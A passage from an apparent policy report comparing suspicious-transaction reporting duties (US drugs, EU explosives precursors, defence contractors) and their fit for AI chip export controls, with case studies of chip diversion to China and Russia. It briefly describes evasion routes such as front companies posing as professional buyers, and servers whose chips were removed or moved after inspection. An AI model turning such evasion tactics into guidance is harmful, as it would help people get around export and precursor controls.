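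The law leaves a gap for buyers who pose as professionals. Most EU countries ban the general public from buying the more dangerous precursors, and the others require a licence, which the seller must check at every sale. A business buyer must provide proof of identity, company details and the intended use, but the seller can skip these checks for a year if the customer's purchases don't change much. Hübelbauer (2026), in *Preparing Bomb Attacks by Exploiting Professional User Status*, argues that this imbalance helps people obtain chemicals under false pretences. A would-be bomber with a registered cleaning business, like a front company with a plausible packaging plant, gives the seller nothing to report if the cover story is good enough.

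Reports go to a national contact point that must be reachable day and night. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists sixteen for Germany, one in each state police force. The seller reports to the country where the transaction took place, so if someone buys small amounts in three countries, the police see the pattern only if the contact points share information.

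Every year governments must tell the Commission how many suspicious transactions, thefts and disappearances their sellers reported. The regulation does not require the Commission to publish these counts, and no one could tell from a published total how many reports led the police to a bomb-maker. The Commission had to complete an evaluation by 2 February 2026. It held a public consultation in the spring of 2025 and was still working on the evaluation that November. The case for the stricter duty is still based more on the failings of the old one than on evidence that the new one works.

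### Suspicious contacts at defence contractors

American companies that hold classified information must report suspicious contacts, such as a stranger's attempt to obtain that information or compromise an employee with access to it. The reports go to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), a Pentagon agency that oversees around 10,000 companies. It received nearly 24,000 reports in the 2021 fiscal year, according to HSToday. By August 2025 it was receiving about 30,000 a year, according to a speech by its assistant director for industrial security, reported in *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries* (Vergun, 2025). That averages about three reports per company. The increase could be due to more spying or more diligent reporting, and the totals don't show which.

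Analysts narrow the 30,000 reports to the 4,000 or 5,000 that credibly describe hostile activity. They look for common features in these, such as the technology the strangers wanted and how they approached the company. The results go into an annual threat assessment that identifies the sectors, companies and people at risk. Other intelligence agencies also use the assessment.

DCSA shares some of this analysis with the companies. In one recent set of findings, it attributed 21% of cases to the exploitation of experts, such as through offers of paid consulting, and 16% to the exploitation of business relationships, including those with suppliers. In the same announcement, it asked companies for more reports. An engineer who has read that spies offer consulting fees is more likely to recognise such an offer, so the findings can improve the next year's reporting. But a company can't learn from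 percentages which consulting firm to avoid, and DCSA, like the officials who run outreach programmes, can't name suspects to thousands of companies.

DCSA also inspects its contractors, and in the 2025 fiscal year it carried out over 4,600 security reviews and documented over 800 violations, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO. These figures cover security failings in general, so they don't show how often companies failed to report a suspicious contact.

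### Defensive over-reporting

A company that is penalized for failing to report a suspicious order, but not for filing a useless report, may report far more orders than it suspects. This defensive over-reporting can make the few reports that matter hard to find.

Suppose filing a report costs a company $20 in staff time, and failing to report an illicit enquiry costs it $50,000 on average, allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. The company then saves money by reporting any enquiry with more than a 0.04% chance of being illicit, since 0.04% of $50,000 is $20. In the earlier illustration, 0.1% of enquiries were illicit, so the cheapest policy would be to forward all 100,000 unread, leaving officials to find the 100 illicit ones. A higher penalty would strengthen the incentive to report everything.

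The drug rules discourage this by making a report more expensive, since a distributor that reports an order must refuse it or investigate before shipping. If refusal costs $500 in lost profit, reporting is worthwhile only when the chance of diversion is above about 1%. A distributor would still report an order with a 7% chance of being illicit, but it wouldn't report every order. The drawback is that employees who want the sale have a reason to make a suspicious order look normal, as they did at Masters, where the problem was under-reporting.

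DEA's *Suspicious Orders of Controlled Substances* (2020), a proposed rule, would have formalised two options for distributors who received a doubtful order. They could report and refuse it at once, or take up to seven days to investigate and report it only if doubts remained. The second option would reduce needless reports, but it relies on the company that profits from the sale to investigate diligently. Frier Levitt thought the proposal resembled McKesson's 2008 settlement and feared it would cause the same confusion.

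The EU tries to limit needless reports by how it defines a suspicious transaction. A seller must weigh all the circumstances and give the details that made it suspicious, which is hard to do without examining the sale. Officials must also hold regular exchanges with sellers and run awareness campaigns at least once a year, and they can use both to explain which reports help.

DCSA accepts a large number of weak reports and pays analysts to sort them. This suits an agency looking for trends, because an approach to one contractor may seem harmless but match six others. It would work less well for a shipment leaving on Friday if the report about it were one of several hundred that week.

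### The choices in designing a duty

| | US controlled drugs | EU explosives precursors | US defence contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Registered manufacturers and distributors | Sellers and online marketplaces | Companies cleared for classified work |
| What triggers a report | An unusual order, unless an investigation clears it | Reasonable grounds to suspect illegal bomb-making | A suspected attempt to reach secrets or compromise staff |
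| What happens to the order | The company refuses it or investigates before shipping | The seller may refuse or fill it | There is often no order |
| Penalty for silence | Fines and loss of registration | Set by each country | Possible loss of clearance |

The reporting deadline has to suit the goods. A day is a long time for a sale at a shop counter, but a company may need a week to find out who owns a foreign trading firm. The deadline's starting point also matters. In the EU, the deadline runs from when the seller considers the transaction suspicious. This gives an honest seller time to ask questions, but it also lets a careless one avoid the deadline by never deciding whether the transaction is suspicious.

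Protection from liability is the least developed part of these regimes. The EU regulation has no article that shields a seller from a lawsuit by a customer it wrongly reported, though national law may provide some protection. Under the Masters ruling, a drug distributor that reports a suspicious order and declines to fill it has no further duty to investigate. The ruling does not protect the distributor over earlier sales to the same pharmacy, which the report may lead DEA to examine. Contractors have less to fear, because a report about a stranger's email usually describes someone else's misconduct. An exporter that reports a long-standing customer, like the distributor, may draw scrutiny to its own earlier sales.

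### Would the same duty work for AI chips?

The test for suspicious drug orders would work badly for AI chips. It compares an order with the customer's past orders, which suits pharmacies because they reorder the same medicines month after month. Companies that buy AI chips place a few very large orders, and many are new or growing fast. A six-month limit would flag every order from an honest buyer that was expanding, and it could not judge a first order, including one from a front company set up for a single purchase.

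Drug distributors can also find out a good deal about what happens after the sale. Masters could ask for a list of what a pharmacy had dispensed, which might show that most of the pharmacy's business was in controlled drugs. Masters' staff also visited pharmacies and could look for out-of-state licence plates in the car park. For a chip seller, the equivalent would be a distributor's customer list, which distributors often keep to themselves. DEA can also suspend or revoke the registration of a pharmacy or distributor that misbehaves. BIS does not license foreign resellers in this way, and it would struggle to enforce a reporting duty on a distributor in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur that has no American business to lose.

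The EU's triggers would suit chips better because they concern the customer's behaviour and don't depend on previous orders. A buyer of a thousand servers who can't say which building will hold them is suspicious even on first contact. The contractors' duty is closer to what export officials need, since it covers approaches that never become orders. Neither rule would help much against a buyer with a well-prepared story.

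A company's incentive to report also depends on the value of the order. If an order would bring $5 million in profit, the $50,000 expected penalty in the illustration would never make it worthwhile to report the order and refuse it. The penalty would have to grow with the size of the sale, or the government would have to let the company report without automatically losing the order.

Chip orders are easier to check in one respect. A company that handles a few hundred large orders a year can have a specialist examine each one, which no drug distributor could do. A government could also require a report on every order above a certain size, suspicious or not. The company would then not have to judge which orders to report and would gain nothing from defensive reporting, but officials would have to find the suspicious orders without knowing which ones the sales staff doubted. A fixed size would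 also give buyers a reason to split their orders, and sellers could help them, as Masters' employees helped their customers.

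## How far down the chain can chipmakers, server vendors and distributors see?

Under a reporting duty, a supplier can report only what it knows. An AI chip usually passes through several companies before anyone switches it on, and each company knows its own customer much better than its customer's customer.

### From the foundry to the tenant

In a hypothetical sale, Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, orders 1,600 chips from a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia sells them to a server vendor, which builds them into 200 computers with eight chips each. A distributor in Singapore buys the computers and resells them to a company that runs a data centre in Malaysia. That operator rents out the computing to tenants, who connect over the internet and may be in any country.

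Each company keeps the records it needs to get paid, honour its guarantees and obey the law. They would normally look something like this:

| Company | What it records itself | What others have to tell it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | The designer's orders, batch numbers, where it sent the chips | Who buys the chips |
| Chip designer | The direct buyer, billing and shipping addresses, chip serial numbers | Which data centre received each chip |
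| Server vendor | The buyer, the delivery address, which chips are in which computer, warranty claims, repair visits | Whether the buyer resold the computer |
| Distributor | Its customers' names, payments and delivery addresses | What happened after delivery |
| Data centre operator | The computers on its floor, their power use, tenants' contracts and payments | Who is behind a tenant |

Serial numbers connect these records, but investigators have to find a chip before they can trace it. If they find one in Shenzhen, they can ask the server vendor which computer it went into, and then ask the distributor who bought that computer. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that individual chips are much harder to follow once they are inside complete servers, and mentions smuggling schemes in which people removed the chips after an inspection.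 The serial number on a server's case therefore lets an inspector confirm where the case is, but not whether the chips are still inside.

The chip designer can also ask the distributor for point-of-sale data, a report of what it sold and to whom. A warranty claim can correct a false report, but the buyer of a smuggled server may pay a local workshop for repairs instead of filing a claim.

Some chips take a much shorter route. Nvidia's accounts for the quarter to 26 July 2026 list cloud companies and AI developers among its direct customers, alongside distributors and computer makers (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia earned $48.7 billion of its $89.0 billion in data-centre revenue from "hyperscale" customers, the well-known giant cloud companies that buy for their own enormous sites. The other $40.3 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises, where long chains are probably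 more common.

### Where is a sale?

A billing address shows where the customer handles its invoices, which may be far from the chips. A customer may have its finance office in Singapore, its headquarters in Texas and the servers in Malaysia. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia put 18% of its revenue in Singapore by billing location, but said that it had shipped less than 2% there. Its customers were using Singapore to centralise their invoicing.

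Late in 2025 Nvidia began to sort its revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters instead of by billing location. It says in *Segment Information*, a note to its next annual accounts, that this gives a better picture of where its revenue comes from. It also recalculated earlier years, which raised the figure for China and Hong Kong in the year to January 2025 from $17.1 billion to $25.0 billion, with no change in where the chips had been shipped.

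The new method is no better at showing where the chips are. For the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia attributes $60.1 billion to customers with headquarters in the United States, $27.0 billion to those in Taiwan, $7.9 billion to those in China and Hong Kong, and $1.3 billion to those in the rest of the world. Taiwan's share presumably reflects its many server manufacturers. If one of them supplied the Malaysian data centre's computers, Nvidia's sale counts as Taiwanese, and these figures would not show a suspicious rise in Malaysia. Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping location may differ from the headquarters location.

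The Chinese figure is also easy to misread. Nvidia says its shipments to China of Hopper data-centre products, the family that includes the H200, made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. At least $7.0 billion of the revenue from Chinese-headquartered customers therefore came from other sales. Nvidia's worldwide revenue from everything outside data centres, such as gaming and workstation chips, was only $7.2 billion, so those products can hardly account for all of it. Some of the money may have paid for networking equipment, or for parts that Chinese-owned manufacturers built into computers for buyers elsewhere. Nvidia doesn't break it down, and the figure isn't evidence of smuggling.

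These are accounts for investors, and Nvidia's sales staff can look up the shipping address of any order. But even the company is less certain about what happens after the first sale. Nvidia describes its revenue from indirect customers, those who buy through its direct customers, as "an estimation" based on purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources. It has to make this estimate for a growing business. In November, Nvidia announced that data-centre revenue had reached $107.6 billion in the following quarter.

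### "Our customers' customers' customer"

In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that people had smuggled computers containing Nvidia chips into China, and attributed this to a complicated supply chain. He said Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which combine them with other companies' components and supply the finished systems to data centres and cloud providers (Deccan Chronicle, *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips*, 2026). He said the diversion happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

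In the hypothetical chain, Nvidia's customer is the server vendor, the customer's customer is the distributor, and the third customer is the data centre operator in Malaysia. Huang describes the trade accurately, but his description is less convincing as a reason why Nvidia couldn't know more, because Nvidia can set conditions when it sells. It could require resale reports that name the operator and list the serial numbers, and the right to audit the distributor's files and visit the data centre. Customers might object, but Nvidia told investors in August that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, so buyers waiting for chips are in a poor position to refuse.

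Nvidia could also ask for proof that the building has enough power for the servers. A server with eight AI chips has typically drawn around ten kilowatts in recent years, so 200 of them need about two megawatts, not counting cooling. If the Malaysian operator's contract with the power company covers 500 kilowatts, it can run at most 50 servers, and the other 150 need explaining. Officials noticed this kind of mismatch at Megaspeed, a large buyer based in Singapore. Huang testified that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after the company obstructed some inspections of its unopened boxes, so Nvidia can evidently inspect a customer's data centre when it wants to.

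Nvidia knows some sites extremely well. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee part of the lease payments for a campus in Ohio that will house only Nvidia's computing equipment and that OpenAI will lease for twenty years. Nvidia knows the building, the landlord and the user because it could lose up to $105 billion under the guarantee. How far a chipmaker sees therefore depends partly on how much money it has at risk. When a distributor sells 200 servers, Nvidia risks hardly any financial loss, even if the servers end up in the wrong country.

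### One dishonest link

Most of the records Nvidia could ask for would still come from the intermediaries. If a local reseller stands between the distributor and the data centre, information about the end user passes through three companies before it reaches Nvidia. Suppose each company passes on the correct name for 90% of the units. If their mistakes are independent, Nvidia knows the true end user for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of units. That share would be 90% if all three made their mistakes on the same units, and 70% if their mistakes never overlapped.

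That calculation assumes that the companies are merely careless, but a company that diverts chips has a reason to lie. Suppose the local reseller diverts ten of every 1,000 units and reveals the real buyer for only 2% of those, while the other two companies are as reliable as before. Nvidia then learns the true end user for 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 1.6%, of the diverted units. It still knows the end user for 72% of all units, so the overall figure hardly reflects the diversion.

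Honest mistakes also look different from diversion. An honest company that loses track of a customer often leaves the name blank, which Nvidia can see and ask about. A diverter will supply a plausible name, because a blank would raise suspicion. In this example, Nvidia lacks the right name for about 270 honestly sold units, and it could investigate all of them and find only bad bookkeeping.

Better paperwork helps little with diverted units. If all three companies improved from 90% to 99% on ordinary units, and the two honest ones did so on diverted units too, Nvidia would know the end user for 97% of ordinary units but only 2% of diverted ones. A check that doesn't depend on the reseller helps much more. If visits to data centres exposed one in five diverted units, the share of diverted units whose end user Nvidia knows would rise from 1.6% to about 21%, even if the paperwork didn't improve.

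The 2% figure is invented, and a real diverter might be more careless than that. Any of the three companies could also be the dishonest one.

### American chips in Russian weapons

The best-documented test of what chipmakers know involves chips much less advanced than AI chips. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, investigators took apart fallen missiles and drones and found American components in them. According to Army Technology, four companies made more than 40% of the nearly 2,500 components analysed: Analog Devices (about 16%), Texas Instruments (15%), AMD and Intel (5% each).

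The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations opened an inquiry into the four companies in September 2023 and published its staff's findings a year later in *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). All four said their direct customers were not the main source of the diversion, which left their customers' customers as the explanation. Huang gave the same explanation two years later.

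Early in 2024 BIS gave each of the four companies customs data and asked them to compare it with their records of customers, distributors' customers and, where they had them, buyers further down the chain. All four found companies they had missed that might be supplying Russia, and took steps to end those sales. AMD then ran a special search with commercial risk software and found eleven more. The staff pointed out that the companies could have made this comparison earlier, because the KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, had used similar data in a report in June 2023. Several banks contacted the institute about that report, but no chipmaker did.

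Some of the warning signs were large. The four companies' combined exports to Armenia, Finland, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Turkey nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022. Kazakhstan received more than 550 times as many chips in 2023 as in 2021, an increase that domestic demand can't easily explain. But sales figures didn't reveal the main route. Most of the chips that reached Russia are thought to have gone through China and Hong Kong, and the four companies' exports there fell over the same period. Those exports were so large that the share going on to Russia wasn't noticeable in the totals.

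In other cases the chipmaker had never collected the information. Texas Instruments sold chips on its website without requiring the buyer to name an end user. When BIS asked about purchases by someone who seemed to be supplying Russia, the company had only the buyer's checkbox declaration that the goods were not for military use. In July 2023, Texas Instruments also received a detailed tip about a customer of its largest distributor, with company names and photographs of boxes supposedly bound for Russia. The company investigated and blocked the customer, but did not audit the distributor.

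Analog Devices found more by setting up a team to examine distributors' resale data, customers' outstanding orders and stock levels. The team blocked $66 million of sales in the 2023 fiscal year. An AMD official described audits of distributors as "scripted" and "not difficult", yet neither Texas Instruments nor Intel routinely audited its distributors' export controls.

The staff also examined how the companies answered trace requests from Conflict Armament Research (CAR), an organisation that documents weapons in war zones. CAR's investigators read the markings on a recovered chip and ask its manufacturer when it was made, which distributor received it and who was supposed to use it. Unlike an end-user statement, a trace starts where the chip was found and works back towards the seller, so nobody can mislead the investigators about where the chip ended up.

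| Company | Trace requests | Substantive answers | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | 23 in the records it supplied | 23 | Three to four months |
| Intel | Total unclear | 31, of uncertain use | One to 14 months |
| Texas Instruments | More than 100 | None by July 2024 | – |
| Analog Devices | 20 | None by March 2024 | – |

Excluding Intel, whose total is unknown, the companies had answered at most 16% of the requests on record. This mostly reflects how willing they were to answer. Texas Instruments began to search its files only after the subcommittee announced a hearing with a witness from CAR, and Analog Devices said it contacted CAR in July 2024 after learning that the US government trusted the organisation. Intel answered one question about distributors by referring to the list on its public website.

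AMD's answers are the most informative about what a chipmaker can know. They gave the date of manufacture and, for some products, the date of shipment, the distributor and the intended end user. Yet even the chips with a named end user had ended up in Russian weapons, so those users had passed them on, never received them or never existed. AMD had already decided in November 2023 to audit whether its distributors were really selling to the customers they named.

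All of this is now more than two years old. By September 2024 Analog Devices had stopped selling through brokers and planned to audit every distributor's export controls each year, and Texas Instruments was working on its backlog of trace requests. That December, however, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the inquiry, cited news reports that the Russian military was still getting Texas Instruments parts through front companies in Hong Kong (Fortune, 2024). The subcommittee's report that month also called the Commerce Department's own efforts "inadequate".

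Tracking where its products go is much easier for Nvidia than it was for Texas Instruments. Between January and October 2023, Russia imported $8.8 billion of the goods it most needed for weapons in more than 800,000 transactions, which averaged at most $11,000 each and were often for the kind of parts used in washing machines. AI servers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each and need a building with a large power supply. Their chips also run software that Nvidia writes, which gives it a source of information that makers of simpler chips never had.

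### What location software can add

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that would let data centre operators monitor their chips, including their location. Reuters reported at the time that the software would estimate location from the delay in the chips' communication with Nvidia's servers.

The time a chip takes to reply to a message limits how far away it can be. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer in Singapore messages a chip and receives the reply two milliseconds later, the round trip is at most 400 kilometres, so the chip is within 200 kilometres. That is consistent with a data centre in southern Malaysia and rules out Guangzhou, some 2,600 kilometres away, from which a reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. An operator can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer. The method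 requires each chip to sign its replies with a secret key that nobody can copy, or another machine could reply in its place. It also can't identify a building, so it won't reveal that someone has moved the servers across town.

The answer comes directly from the chip, which appeals to suppliers because the server vendor, distributor and local reseller can't falsify it on the way.

The software is optional, so an operator can decline to install it, and a smuggler will. Nvidia then has to work out why some units haven't checked in. In the earlier example of 1,000 units, ten of them diverted, suppose that none of the diverted units checks in. If 95% of the honest units do, about 60 are silent and one in six of those is diverted, which is a short enough list to be useful for planning visits. If only half of the honest units check in, about 505 are silent and only 2% of those are diverted. The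 software is therefore more useful for catching diversion when more honest customers use it. The Chip Security Act, one of two bills before Congress in December 2026 that would tighten controls on chip exports, could affect how many do.

A chip that fails to check in may not have been diverted. Huang testified that computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months after they reach a data centre. During that time the chips can't check in, and someone could move them without Nvidia noticing, so an inspector who opens boxes is still more useful than software for checking new deliveries.

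Even if a chip reports every day from the right place, the wrong customer may be using it. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Under the November 2026 rule, whether an exporter needs a licence can depend on what it knows about the identity of a data centre's tenants.

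The operator is best placed to find out who is using the chips, because it has the tenant's contract, payments and login records. But a tenant can be a front company too, or rent the computing on to somebody else. A chipmaker sees much less of this, though Nvidia has some information about who rents from its customers. It estimates that one AI developer accounted for a "meaningful amount" of its revenue in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year by renting computing from them.

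Nvidia has also begun to make deals that could help it learn more about who uses its chips. Under a scheme it introduced in mid-2026, selected cloud companies buy its equipment and Nvidia promises to rent capacity from them, typically for six years. The cloud companies can rent out that capacity to other customers instead if they get a better price, and under certain conditions Nvidia takes a share of the revenue. It had committed $36 billion to such deals by late July. To check its share, Nvidia will presumably need some account of what the tenants paid, and it could ask who they are. But Nvidia chooses these partners, and an operator who buys through a reseller to hide a tenant is unlikely to apply.

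## What have chip and server companies told the authorities so far?

In the public cases, chip and server companies have mostly told the authorities about diversion after someone else found it. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most of the world's advanced chips, came closest to volunteering a warning, but an outside laboratory had alerted it first. Other useful reports may still be secret. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that its due diligence has led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers, but Nvidia's published statement gives no examples.

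### The TSMC chip in a Huawei processor

In autumn 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian laboratory that takes electronic products apart, found a chip made by TSMC inside an Ascend 910B, then Huawei's leading AI processor. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since September 2020. Reuters reported that TechInsights told TSMC before publishing its findings, and that TSMC then notified the US Commerce Department. TSMC also stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose orders matched the chip in the Huawei processor. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei and said it had sent TSMC a report to prove it.

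The Commerce Department acted quickly on the notice, ordering TSMC that November to stop supplying Chinese customers with advanced AI chips and putting Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. But Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made almost three million chips to the design Sophgo ordered before the warning came, and that they had probably gone to Huawei.

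TSMC has told investors that a foundry's place in the supply chain limits what it can know about the final user. That is true of most orders, but a foundry does receive the design. TSMC had manufactured Huawei's previous Ascend processor until 2020, so its engineers had an earlier Huawei design to compare with Sophgo's. It isn't public whether anyone compared them, or whether they were similar enough to reveal Huawei's involvement. The quantity was a simpler clue, because Sophgo was a little-known designer and TSMC could have asked which of Sophgo's customers wanted so many AI processors. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more.

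### Checks on Nvidia's customers

TechInsights found the TSMC chip by obtaining a Huawei processor and opening it. But smuggled Nvidia servers usually sit in private data centres, where no outside laboratory can examine them, so officials have to ask the sellers.

In 2024 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia how its chips had been reaching China, according to The Information, a technology news outlet. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reports that Nvidia in turn asked Dell and Supermicro to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. This was sensible because the server vendors knew the delivery addresses, but it also meant asking each vendor to look for problems with its own sales. No count of missing servers from these checks has become public.

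Some customers have reportedly deceived inspectors. In December 2025 The Information reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using banned chips that had gone to China after they passed an inspection by server companies, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate such schemes and would pursue any tip it received. If the report is right, a server company could have truthfully told officials that it had seen the chips in the right place, even if they left a week later.

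Sellers have also stopped some orders before delivery. US prosecutors allege that in October 2023 three business partners ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of which contained chips that needed a licence for China. The three allegedly invented buyers in Thailand and faked the end-user certificates. Gerut writes that one company's compliance controls stopped the sale, and that a later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed. The company has not been named, and it isn't clear whether it reported the order at the time. In March 2024, the partners were allegedly still looking for clients; one was drafting a pitch, and another told him to delete every reference to China. The authorities did not take the three into custody until March 2026.

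### Fraud charges in Singapore

In February 2025 Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the machines. K. Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, said Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. The authorities believed the servers might contain Nvidia chips but did not yet know whether Malaysia was their final destination. Shanmugam did not link the case to DeepSeek or any other Chinese buyer. Prosecutors later put the value of the transactions at about $390 million. The court adjourned the case repeatedly during 2025 as the police kept investigating.

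According to prosecutors, the server vendors were victims who had asked who the end user was and received a false answer. If officials had requested their records, Dell and Supermicro could have handed over every document and still named the wrong end user. Shanmugam said the police had acted on an anonymous tip, so someone outside the government evidently knew more than the records showed. Nobody has publicly identified the informant in this case or in the 2003 spark gap case.

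The charges are also a reason for suppliers to keep customers' false statements. Singapore was prosecuting an alleged lie to a company, so the forms in that company's files could become the main evidence.

### Supermicro and the accused insiders

In March 2026, US prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro. They accuse him of masterminding a scheme to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw, who had been a business development executive and board member, has pleaded not guilty. The US case also involves a Supermicro sales manager in Taiwan and a broker who used to work for the company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*.

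Taiwanese prosecutors have been investigating what they describe as a separate but similar scheme. They searched the premises of three suspects in May 2026 and raided Supermicro's Taiwanese offices in June. The inquiry grew to include workers at Albatron Technology, which distributes Supermicro's products, and at Chief Telecom, which runs data centres. In July the authorities detained an Nvidia employee surnamed Chang on suspicion of falsifying business documents. Selling AI chips to China was not in itself a crime in Taiwan, so the prosecutors relied on laws against forgery and fraud. Neither they nor their American counterparts have accused Supermicro itself or Nvidia itself of wrongdoing.

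If the allegations are true, they explain why a company might fail to report a diversion that some of its own people knew about. A control office relies on sales staff to pass on what customers tell them. When a sales manager is part of the scheme, the office receives a tidy file with a plausible end user. A clerk who noticed something wrong would have to accuse a senior colleague, or even a founder on the board. If a request from officials reaches someone involved in the scheme, that person learns what investigators suspect and has time to prepare answers.

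Comparing the records of different companies helps only if the people who wrote them aren't working together. The earlier calculation about resellers assumed that one dishonest company hid the diverted units and the others reported as best they could. The people under investigation in Taiwan worked for a chipmaker, a server vendor, a distributor and a data centre operator. If people at all four were working together, their records would agree, and an auditor might well find that reassuring.

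In response to the detention, Nvidia called smuggling a "nonstarter" and said diverted products would get no service, support or updates. It had already drawn up a list of approved buyers that month. Supermicro began an internal investigation, and in April it received a second subpoena from the US securities regulator. In December the Justice Department subpoenaed Nvidia for information about both the Supermicro case and Megaspeed, according to The Jerusalem Post (*US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*). Nvidia received the subpoenas as a witness (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*).

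### Megaspeed's purchases

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is the best-documented case, although no court has tested the evidence. It split in 2023 from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, and soon bought $2 billion of Nvidia chips, according to *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, World Trade Scanner's summary of a New York Times investigation. Most of the chips came through the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government had sanctioned for helping China's military. The Times later reported that a Megaspeed affiliate had bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026).

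A seller could have had doubts about Megaspeed without secret intelligence, because the company was new, was spending billions and had a Chinese former parent. If it was still a Chinese company's subsidiary, unlicensed sales to it after November 2023 could have been illegal even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. Nvidia said that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders, according to Thairath Online, a Thai news site. US investigators have been examining the ownership and have not announced a conclusion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

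The Commerce Department opened the US inquiry in 2024 after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026), so the inquiry does not seem to have started with a supplier's report. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, later testified that US authorities had asked for records related to Megaspeed in late 2024. In May 2025, BIS asked Nvidia for a much broader set, covering direct and indirect sales. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month, according to the joint statement. Nvidia apparently had some sign of official interest in Megaspeed about half a year before it stopped selling to the company.

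### Nvidia's count and its inspections

The most serious doubts about what Nvidia told the authorities come from reporting by Bloomberg, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, summarises. Nvidia's statements and the information that casts doubt on them are as follows:

| What Nvidia said | Conflicting information |
|---|---|
| It gave US officials a count of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners | Bloomberg found the count 50,000 chips short |
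| In mid-November 2025 it said its inventory checks had found everything in the right place | In December 2025 it said it had checked more warehouses, which held the missing hardware |
| It told officials it had visited eight data centre operators | Two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware |
| It has said since that it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025 | Malaysian trade records list at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, that Megaspeed imported in November 2025 |

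The 50,000 chips were missing from Nvidia's list of sales but may still have been in data centres. An official who took the list to Malaysia and found every chip on it would have had no reason to look for the others.

There may be an innocent explanation, since Nvidia depends on server vendors to report who bought their machines, and those reports can be incomplete. Bloomberg's figure could also be too high, for instance if some chips crossed two borders and were counted twice in trade records. But Nvidia could have compared its figures with trade records, as Bloomberg did. In the inquiry into American chips in Russian weapons, chipmakers had likewise failed to check customs data that outsiders were already using. When two House committees interviewed Teter in December 2026, Representative John Moolenaar asked him whether he was surprised that the media knew more about Nvidia's customers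 than Nvidia did, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026).

Nvidia's November 2025 statement that everything was in the right place was at best incomplete, because a month later the company found missing hardware in other warehouses. Nvidia didn't tell Bloomberg how many chips it found there, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the missing hardware that accounts for.

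The accounts of the two data centre operators are harder to interpret. Megaspeed might have moved its equipment after Nvidia's visit, or rented the space through a subsidiary whose name the operators didn't connect with it. Nvidia might also have visited and found nothing, in which case its account of the visit would be true but weak evidence that the chips were safe. Nvidia declined to comment to Bloomberg on the discrepancy. Bloomberg's earlier investigation had found that Megaspeed imported more chips than its known data centres seemed able to hold, but no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China.

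Teter's testimony suggests that Nvidia tolerated small numbers of missing chips. According to *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, he indicated that in 2025 he might not have taken a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. At the average price of Megaspeed's November imports, 50 chips from the Blackwell family, which includes the GB300, would be worth more than $2 million. Some tolerance is reasonable, because staff make counting errors and servers sit in unopened boxes. But a company that reports only large losses would not alert officials to a diverter who takes 40 chips at a time.

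### When and why Nvidia stopped selling

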